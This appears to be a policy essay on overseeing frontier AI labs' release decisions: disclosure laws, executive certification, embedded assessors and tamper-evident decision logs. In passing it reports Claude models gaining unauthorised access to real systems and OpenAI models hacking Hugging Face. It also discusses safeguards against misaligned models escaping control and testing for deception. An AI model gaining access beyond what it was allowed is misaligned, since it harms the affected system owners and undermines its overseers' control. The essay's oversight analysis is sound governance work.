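Anthropic's clearest recent sacrifice came shortly after the listing. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment.

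*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the announcement of the delay in full. The announcement begins "We recently decided" and does not mention the board or the trust, or credit the decision to Amodei personally. Amodei is both the chief executive and a director, so "we" could mean management, the board or the company in general. Management is most likely, since he announced the delay on his own website in an essay about his views on AI policy. But as with OpenAI's "we", this is only a guess based on who was speaking.

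Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is stronger evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pause in August, because a company whose models have just broken into someone else's systems has other reasons to stop. In July, however, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. As with OpenAI's pause, outsiders can tell little from the delay about which body insisted on it.

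Anthropic's apparent change of course makes outside pressure on management a little more plausible. In late October, Mowshowitz read the listing documents as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from accepting evaluators inside the company. About a month later, it had delayed a major training run alone. The trust or the board may have pushed for the delay, but Amodei may equally have changed his mind, or thought a six-week delay was too short to conflict with what the company had told investors.

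*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. The word "recently" leaves open whether the company decided to delay training before or after that day. A dated board minute would show when the decision was made and whether the directors approved it or heard about it later.

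Some forecasters want a far longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that making the risks very small would take many years. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because six weeks may set Anthropic back considerably against its rivals while doing little to reduce the overall danger. Only the setback to Anthropic matters for judging how serious the company was.

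Amodei's essay also commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait applies to every new model, and each time somebody at Anthropic will have a reason to cut it short. The directors and trustees could notice a shortened wait only if they knew when training had ended and when researchers had first used the model.

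## Disclosure laws and signed certifications

The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only because Elon Musk sued the company. California, New York and the European Union now have rules requiring AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk. But the resulting disclosures mostly describe a process and contain little about who approved a particular model.

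### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The framework must cover ten subjects, two of which concern governance. The company must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that it carries out the rest of the framework. The law does not require the company to name who makes the decision or to involve its board.

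By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework. A committee's decision could appear under that last item. If a company's framework promised that a board committee would approve every model above some danger level, the company would have to summarise that step for each such model, and could face a penalty for skipping it or lying about it. SB 53 is therefore about as strong on governance as the company's own promises, which gives the company a reason to promise little about its board.

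Some of the most relevant information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. According to a legislative analysis, lawmakers removed a requirement to publish such assessments and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that would also have required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

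SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

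The law mentions directors only in its whistleblower provisions. Large developers must give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses. This could help a board that otherwise hears about safety mainly from the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But quarterly reports may come too late, since OpenAI went from a first public warning to the launch of GPT-6 Astra in 27 days. The duty also covers only the developer's own directors, and OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a separate nonprofit. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would have to rely on his own right to see what the company's directors see.

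### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers had replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, so the two laws require much the same account of internal governance. Safety incident reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services. A new office there shares enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

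The new office can also write rules. It might use that power to ask companies who approved each release. This would add little paperwork and be much more useful to outsiders than another general description of governance.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter has the most detailed governance duties of the three. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for checking that the controls work. The code suggests a board committee as one possible overseer. Signatories also explain to the European Commission's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, but the public gets summaries at most.

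| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Duty on internal governance | Describe practices that ensure the company carries out its framework | Largely the same as California's | Assign responsibility for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance |
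| Who receives the documents | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal-use summaries | The public; the Department of Financial Services for incidents | The AI Office; the public for some summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, including for false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading information given to the Commission |
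| Does it reveal who approved a release? | Only if the company's framework makes the approval a step | Probably the same | Perhaps to the AI Office, but not reliably to the public |

A company can therefore comply with all three and still leave the public unable to tell whether its board approved a model, heard about it afterwards or never discussed it. Regulators can learn more by asking follow-up questions, but a regulator that receives a tidy summary has to suspect something before it asks.

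The rules also didn't cover the most serious known incident of 2026. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury, although the law also covers some other kinds of events. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that this went against the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. A wider definition might reveal such incidents sooner, but the state still might not learn who had decided to keep the tests running.

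### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller document that the EU code requires. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, and the two differ considerably on who decides what.

| Role | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
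|---|---|---|
| Final decision on a release | The chief executive or a person he designates | Not stated; a model "may be approved" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews each covered release and makes a recommendation | Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions and require reports; the board can reverse a decision | Receives important changes to the framework "for oversight" |
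| Board of OpenAI Ireland | No role | Oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes" |

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as "the CEO or a person designated by them". OpenAI attributed the Astra release to "OpenAI leadership's determination". If the company used the phrase in the same sense, Sam Altman or someone he had chosen approved the launch.

According to the same appendix, leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster" a launch. This makes the group look less independent, and its agreement with the chief executive is therefore fairly weak evidence that anyone tested his judgement. However, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations. If the company keeps that promise, a record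 of what the staff advised exists for every covered release.

Almost none of this is in the newer framework. OpenAI names two companies in its group, OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Ireland, as responsible for managing risk, and leaves further detail on releases to the older appendix. It does not name the directors of OpenAI Ireland or explain what they would do if they disagreed with the American parent. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the framework, and the safety committee sees important changes but has no stated right to approve them.

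SB 53 penalises a company for failing to comply with its official framework, and OpenAI's is now the newer one. The reference to the appendix might make the appendix binding too, but a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that referring to further detail isn't a promise to follow it. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI could change who approves releases without breaking the law.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down" and doubts OpenAI's commitment to anything that appears only in the older Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI chose which promises to put where a regulator could most easily enforce them, and it left out the chief executive's responsibility for releases and the board's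 power to reverse his decisions. Keeping a short legal document separate from a longer internal one is not sinister in itself.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began before the new framework existed. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law.

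The argument is about one table in the Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, before "large-scale internal deployment", and it lists no exception. The next column, which explains the danger, describes such a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

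OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the requirement's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and "internal expert judgments, including from our Safety Advisory Group" supported this, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

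The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had led the field in completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who later co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The literal text favours the critics, because the column that lists the safeguards has no autonomy condition. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape on its own. A second table also gives that reading some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy. But OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour while admitting in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range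 autonomy, the factor its reading depends on, and that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate if the safeguards had applied.

The Safety Advisory Group judged the model's autonomy, but OpenAI has not said whether the group, the chief executive or the lawyers chose this reading of the rule, or whether the safety committee heard about it. That choice may be a more important decision for a governance body than the launch, because it determines what every later model has to satisfy.

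The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If there is one, the dates of the internal discussion could matter. If staff wrote down their interpretation months before the launch, that would support OpenAI's account, but if it first appeared just before the launch, it would look more like an excuse. SB 53's good-faith exception would help OpenAI only with its statements, because the law has no matching exception for failing to follow the framework.

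### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

SB 53 puts its main duties on the company, and no named person has to vouch for the framework or the transparency reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made senior executives personally sign certifications of their companies' financial reports.

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They accept responsibility for the internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and bring problems to their attention. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and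 any fraud involving management. A separate section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it does not comply, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification is wilful.

The duty to inform the audit committee would be the most valuable part to copy. If an AI company's chief executive had to certify that the safety committee had received every serious test result, a chief executive who withheld one would be signing a false statement. Committee members would no longer depend entirely on asking the right question to learn about such results.

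An outside accounting firm audits the accounts and, at larger companies, also gives its own opinion on whether the controls over financial reporting work. The auditors don't certify that the executives were honest or that the directors were independent, but they make a false certification riskier because they have looked at many of the same records.

The words "to their knowledge" can protect an executive who carefully avoided finding out, or who can persuade a jury that he didn't know. The first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had committed a huge accounting fraud. Several of his former finance chiefs testified against him, but he denied knowing about the fraud, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. Many companies ask managers below the chief executive to sign their own statements, which makes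 it harder for a senior executive to claim that nobody told him.

### Did the signatures change anything?

In June 2002, in a forerunner of the rule, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, mostly by 14 August. If the certifications gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when they arrived. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no notable reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) looked only at banking groups and found that their shares rose when the executives certified.

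The two results may be compatible. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, so they could learn more from a banker's personal guarantee than from a retailer's. An AI company's safety testing is at least as hard for them to judge, which is a modest reason to expect a signature to be informative there.

Certification may also change behaviour without moving share prices. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, compared how American companies reached their profit targets between 1987 and 2005. Before the act, companies increasingly used accounting adjustments. Afterwards they used fewer of these but more often changed the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act introduced many reforms at once, so the shift cannot be attributed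 to the signatures alone. Similarly, if executives at AI companies had to certify what the safety committee received before each release, they might classify fewer deployments as releases to avoid certifying them.

Companies' statements about their controls were poor predictors of failure. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected accounting errors caused by weak controls. Only a minority had admitted the weakness while their accounts were wrong, so most had told investors that their controls worked.

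One reason may be that companies did not benefit from honesty. A follow-up paper, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015), found no sign that companies suffered more for having hidden a weakness. After a correction, lawsuits and management departures were more common if the company had admitted the weakness beforehand, perhaps because its executives could no longer claim ignorance. An AI company that certified "our safety committee lacked the staff to check this file" would run the same risk if the model later caused harm. A useful certification rule would have to punish a false statement more heavily than an admitted weakness.

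### When a director resigns over a disagreement

American securities rules also require a listed company to tell the SEC within four business days when a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. The report must describe the disagreement, and the company must file any letter the director wrote about it. The company must also give the director a copy of its account and publish any reply. If a director resigns for any other reason, the company only has to report the resignation and its date.

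The SEC's disclosure rule for director resignations should in principle produce good evidence, because the company and the director have opposing interests, each gives an account soon after the event, and a false account can bring in the regulator. In 2006, Hewlett-Packard director Tom Perkins resigned in anger over an investigation into boardroom leaks, and the company reported his departure without giving a reason. It later argued that he had quarrelled with the chairman and not with the company, but the SEC decided in 2007 that it should have disclosed the disagreement. Perkins had pressed for disclosure himself, and the disagreement would probably have stayed private if he had wanted to leave quietly.

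Few departing directors report a disagreement. Doing so may make it harder to get another board seat, and both sides usually prefer to cite "other commitments". The unreported reasons can be important. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) examined independent directors who left unexpectedly, excluding those who had probably just retired. Their companies later performed worse and were more likely to correct their accounts and face lawsuits for securities fraud. Some of these directors may have seen trouble coming and said nothing. Others may have left for unrelated reasons shortly before their companies had bad luck, so a single silent resignation is much weaker evidence of trouble than the average result suggests.

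The rule leaves out some members of AI companies' governance bodies. It covers Anthropic's directors, because Ortutay reported that the company's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, but not the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are not directors. The rule does not yet apply to OpenAI, which is still private. Even if OpenAI lists its shares, the rule would cover only directors of the listed company. Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two members of the safety committee who serve only on the nonprofit's board, could still resign in protest without the company having to explain why. Of the committee's members, they have the fewest ties to the business, so their reasons for leaving would be especially informative.

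### Three statements a person could sign

When an AI lab releases a model, someone could certify that a process exists, that the lab followed it, or that the governance body was free to refuse. Each claim needs different evidence and probably a different signatory.

A general counsel can easily certify that a process exists, for example that a safety committee reviews every major release and can halt one, because the charter and contracts are enough to check this. But such a certification describes only the committee's formal authority, and it would be just as true of a committee that approves everything.

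A certificate that the company followed the process for a particular model is more demanding. It would have to state when the committee received the test results, when it met and what it decided, so emails and calendars could expose a false one. The executive responsible for the launch could sign it, and the committee's chair could confirm the dates. Under such a rule, someone would have had to either notice that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board evaluated it or sign a false certificate. But if Comverse's process had required only that directors sign the list of option grants, they could have honestly certified that they followed it.

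Freedom to refuse is the hardest to certify because it concerns something that did not happen. OpenAI's directors could have sincerely sworn on 17 November 2023 that they were free to dismiss Altman, but they had to take him back within five days. Signatories can vouch for narrower facts, and each group should certify only what it knows. Committee members know whether they had the full file, enough time and access to the staff who ran the tests, and whether anyone told them they could not refuse. Executives know which contracts they had already signed and what a delay would have cost.

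Suppose an outsider gives a committee a 30% chance of having real authority (all figures here are invented). If 99% of committees with real authority and 97% of figureheads could produce a certificate that a process exists, seeing one would leave the estimate at about 30%. If 95% of committees with real authority and 75% of figureheads could produce a certificate of compliance, seeing one would raise the estimate from 30% to about 35%. If members would sign the narrower statements about their freedom on 85% of committees with real authority and 40% of figureheads, their signatures would raise the estimate from 30% to about 48%.

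A missing signature would be even more informative. On the same figures, if members declined to sign the statements about their freedom, the estimate would fall from 30% to about 10%. Outsiders could draw that conclusion only if the company had to publish the certificate with every release and explain any gap, since otherwise it could stop asking its committee to sign.

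## Decision records that an outsider could check

Signing a false certificate is risky only if somebody can compare it with what happened. Researchers have been proposing ways for outsiders to inspect AI companies since at least 2020, and in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company. No AI lab has announced a record of its governance body's decisions that an outsider can check, although the techniques for making one exist.

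### Proposals for outside inspection

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors, addressed the problem that outsiders could not verify AI developers' claims about their own conduct. Its proposals included third-party auditing and audit trails, which are records of how developers built and tested a system. The proposals were mostly ways to check AI systems and computing hardware, not the decisions of a company's board.

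In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues explored a narrower idea, in which an independent reviewer would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Such a review would cover board decisions only if the framework mentions them. At Anthropic, a reviewer could ask to see the approvals that some Risk Reports need from the board and the trust. At OpenAI, where the framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive, a reviewer could find full compliance even if the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had never questioned a launch.

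*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed broader audits, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. They would also judge companies against laws and good practice, since a company can easily keep its promises if it promises very little. They would examine the whole company, because a favourable finding about one model can mislead if a riskier one is running internally. The company's decision-making is one of three things they would study, along with its AI systems and computing hardware.

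The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees of decisions | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Written statements from the company, an organisation chart, some internal decisions about the model under audit | Gaps between the documents and actual practice |
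| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Governance decision records, release checklists, interviews with staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Any decision, with major ones reviewed as they happen; internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Everything, for several independently chosen teams that can inspect at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

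The proposal clearly covers board decisions. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes and interviews with board members among the sources a company might open, but they don't tie either to a particular level, so an auditor working at AAL-1, the minimum they recommend for advanced AI, might see neither. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and in January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began quickly. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have some stake in the idea, but they are frank about what the lower levels would miss.

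One sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". This is the same claim as in a certificate of compliance, and it has the same weakness. The interviews would be more useful, because the auditor is supposed to ask how people make decisions in practice and compare their answers with the written policy.

### What OpenAI's embedded assessors can examine

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, as Anthropic had already promised to do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations for a pilot. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is assigning six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's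 largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

All four assignments are about models and safeguards. None of the published descriptions includes finding out how the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group or management reached a decision, so board decisions are outside the scope of the pilot. An assessor who learned something about them anyway might be unable to publish it.

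*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that the SSC had heard about a launch only afterwards. If OpenAI attested to this, the evidence would be excellent, because the company would be confirming something that embarrassed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but readers might never learn what the engineer had said.

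The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong or repeat gossip. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman relied partly on second-hand information that he had not checked. But the rule also gives the company a say over which of its employees' criticisms become public. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI must approve in advance which employees can talk freely with Apollo, and that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

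Interviews are also less useful if employees are afraid. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the handling of their dismissal from OpenAI had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have a grievance, but Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so he knew from experience how OpenAI's staff worked with outside assessors.

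The rules on disputes are more promising for anyone trying to judge the SSC. Transluce explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, and can approach the committee directly if that is not enough. It will also give the committee its full, unredacted findings. The committee, which has no known staff of its own, would then have at least one source of technical information that management had not edited.

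A dispute over access could show who has real authority. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. If it also reported that executives had refused a request and the SSC had overruled them, outsiders would have an example of the kind that Zico Kolter's testimony did not provide. If the committee never received a dispute, or always sided with management, the evidence would be much harder to interpret.

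Other terms limit what the public can learn. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding about how the company reached a decision, since nobody can repair a past decision and the extra time mainly helps the company prepare its explanation.

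Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had also warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A record of those decisions would let an auditor check whether the company took the findings into account.

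### How a hash fixes a record in time

An auditor who asks for last year's committee records needs to know that nobody has rewritten them since. A cryptographic hash function can help. It is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or make two different files with the same hash.

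A company could use one as follows:

1. The committee's secretary finishes the record and adds a long random number, which the company keeps secret.
2. A computer hashes the record and the random number together, and the company publishes the result.
3. Months later, the company gives an auditor the record and the random number.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published hash, this is the same record that existed on the day of publication.

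The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the record's contents. A record might contain little more than a model's name and the words "approved, 4–0", so without the random number, an outsider could hash every likely outcome and see which one matched.

The company could still cheat by writing two records of the same meeting, publishing a hash of each, and later producing whichever looked better. It could also quietly discard an embarrassing record. An append-only log, which the company can add entries to but can't secretly remove them from, makes this much harder. Records are numbered in sequence, and each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changed entry 17, its hash would change, and so would the hash of every later entry. Anyone who had saved the latest hash would notice. Web browsers already rely on public logs built on similar principles to help detect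 fraudulent website certificates.

Somebody outside the company has to keep copies of the log, because otherwise the company could replace the whole log or show different versions to different people. A regulator and a few independent organisations could each save the latest entry every day.

This would prevent the kind of backdating that happened at Comverse. But it proves only that a record existed by a certain date and that nobody has altered it since. The record may still be false or incomplete, and the members who signed it may not have been free to refuse. Apple's general counsel allegedly had her staff write minutes of a meeting that never took place. She could have published a hash of those minutes the same day, and it would have matched them.

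### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration that combines these techniques with ordinary record-keeping.

Before the committee meets, management files its recommendation with the test results, the alternatives it considered, and any launch date it has already committed to. The company immediately logs a hash of the file. An auditor can later see how long the members had to read it and compare management's recommendation with the committee's decision. Much of the evidence should exist anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues.

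The members then sign and date a numbered record of the question they faced, the evidence they saw, the options open to them, and each person's vote and reasons. They also list any earlier conversations with management about the decision and state whether anybody told them they could not refuse. The company logs the hash of this record before the launch and quotes the record's number in the announcement.

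Suppose management files a recommendation on 3 May to launch a model on 20 May. On 12 May the committee approves the launch by three votes to one, on condition that staff spend another week testing one weakness. The company logs the decision as record 17 that day and launches the model on 27 May. The public can see the record's number and the date of its hash, so anyone could tell if the company had launched first and written the record afterwards. An auditor who opens record 17 can also see the dissent and the condition, and can ask the staff who ran the extra tests what day they received the request.

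The company should also keep earlier drafts of the recommendation. If management added a safeguard because it expected the committee to refuse the model without it, the final file will contain no disagreement, but the drafts and related emails may show why the safeguard was added. Such evidence is one of the few ways to distinguish a committee whose objections managers anticipate from one that would approve anything.

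A company could stage a disagreement. Management might leave out a safeguard that the engineers had already planned so that the committee could appear to insist on it, or a member might agree to cast a harmless dissenting vote. The auditor can look for the safeguard in the engineers' earlier plans and ask whether meeting the committee's condition took extra time or money. A carefully staged dispute could still go undetected, but the company would have to keep several departments' documents consistent with it.

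Members could also settle the matter privately before the meeting. Asking them to list earlier conversations does not stop this, but anyone who left one out would be making a false statement that calendars and interviews might expose. If four part-time directors approved a 200-page file within ten minutes, an auditor would have good reason to ask what they had discussed beforehand.

Decisions that never reach the committee are harder to deal with. Management might classify a release as a commercial matter, or use a risky model internally without telling anyone. The company therefore needs a fixed list of decisions that require a record, such as every major release, every large training run and every exception to a safety rule. The auditor then has to compare the log with what the company did. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and at the higher assurance levels they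 would use records of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs.

Lawyers would probably object that the records contain legal advice. American law protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, and a company that shows them to an outsider may lose that protection. The members could put the advice in a separate annex with its own hash, and note in the main record only who gave it and when. Without this separation, a company could invite a lawyer to every meeting and then withhold all the records.

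A frank record might also help someone suing the company. One Boeing director's sensible email about quality, for example, became evidence against the board. Legislators could restrict the use of these records in court, but lawsuits have been one of the best sources of information about governance bodies, so a broad restriction could do more harm than good. Brundage and colleagues suggest the narrower protection of reducing penalties for companies that find a violation through auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it.

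Security is easier to handle. A hash made with a secret random number reveals nothing about the contents of the record, and an auditor can read the record on the company's premises, using the company's devices. Competitors might infer from the timing of a new entry that a launch is close. The company could avoid this by publishing one combined hash every day, whether or not the committee had decided anything.

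### What a random sample can catch

Opening every record would be expensive, so an auditor might open some of them at random. Suppose a committee produces 40 records in a year, 4 of them are false, and the auditor opens 10. The auditor draws none of the false ones only if all four are among the 30 that stay closed. The chance of this is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 0.30

or about 30%, so the auditor has about a 70% chance of drawing at least one.

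| False records among the 40 | Chance of drawing none if the auditor opens 10 | Chance of drawing none if the auditor opens 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.2% |

Random sampling is likely to catch a company that falsifies records routinely, but likely to miss one that falsifies one record a year, about its most dangerous model. The auditor should therefore examine the records of all the largest releases and a random sample of the rest.

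An auditor may also draw a false record without recognising it. If the auditor recognises only half of the false records they open, the chance of finding none of the 4 rises from 30% to about 58%. The auditor has to compare each record with evidence that its author did not control, such as the date an outside laboratory delivered its results. Checking 10 records carefully may be more useful than skimming 20.

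Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company falsifies a tenth of its records and an 80% chance that it falsifies none. If the auditor draws 10 of 40 records and finds nothing wrong, the 20% should fall to about 7% if the auditor always recognises a false record, and to about 13% if the auditor recognises half of them. Repeated audits would add to the evidence, since a company that falsified 4 of 40 records every year would have only about a 3% chance of getting through three years without the auditor drawing a false one.

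These figures depend on the company not knowing which records the auditor will open. The auditor could choose the records after the year's log closes, using numbers from a public lottery, so that neither side could influence the choice. If the company then refused to open a record and had no good reason, the auditor should assume that the record would have counted against the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing such adverse inferences, which financial auditing standards already allow.

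### Who pays the auditor

The lab is the obvious candidate to pay for an audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on the findings, but acknowledge that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and, at AAL-3, require someone other than the company to pay. They also want a public body to inspect the auditors, like the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created for accounting firms. In financial auditing, the usual warning level for dependence on one client is 10% to 15% of a firm's fees. With so few advanced AI companies to audit, a specialist firm could easily exceed that.

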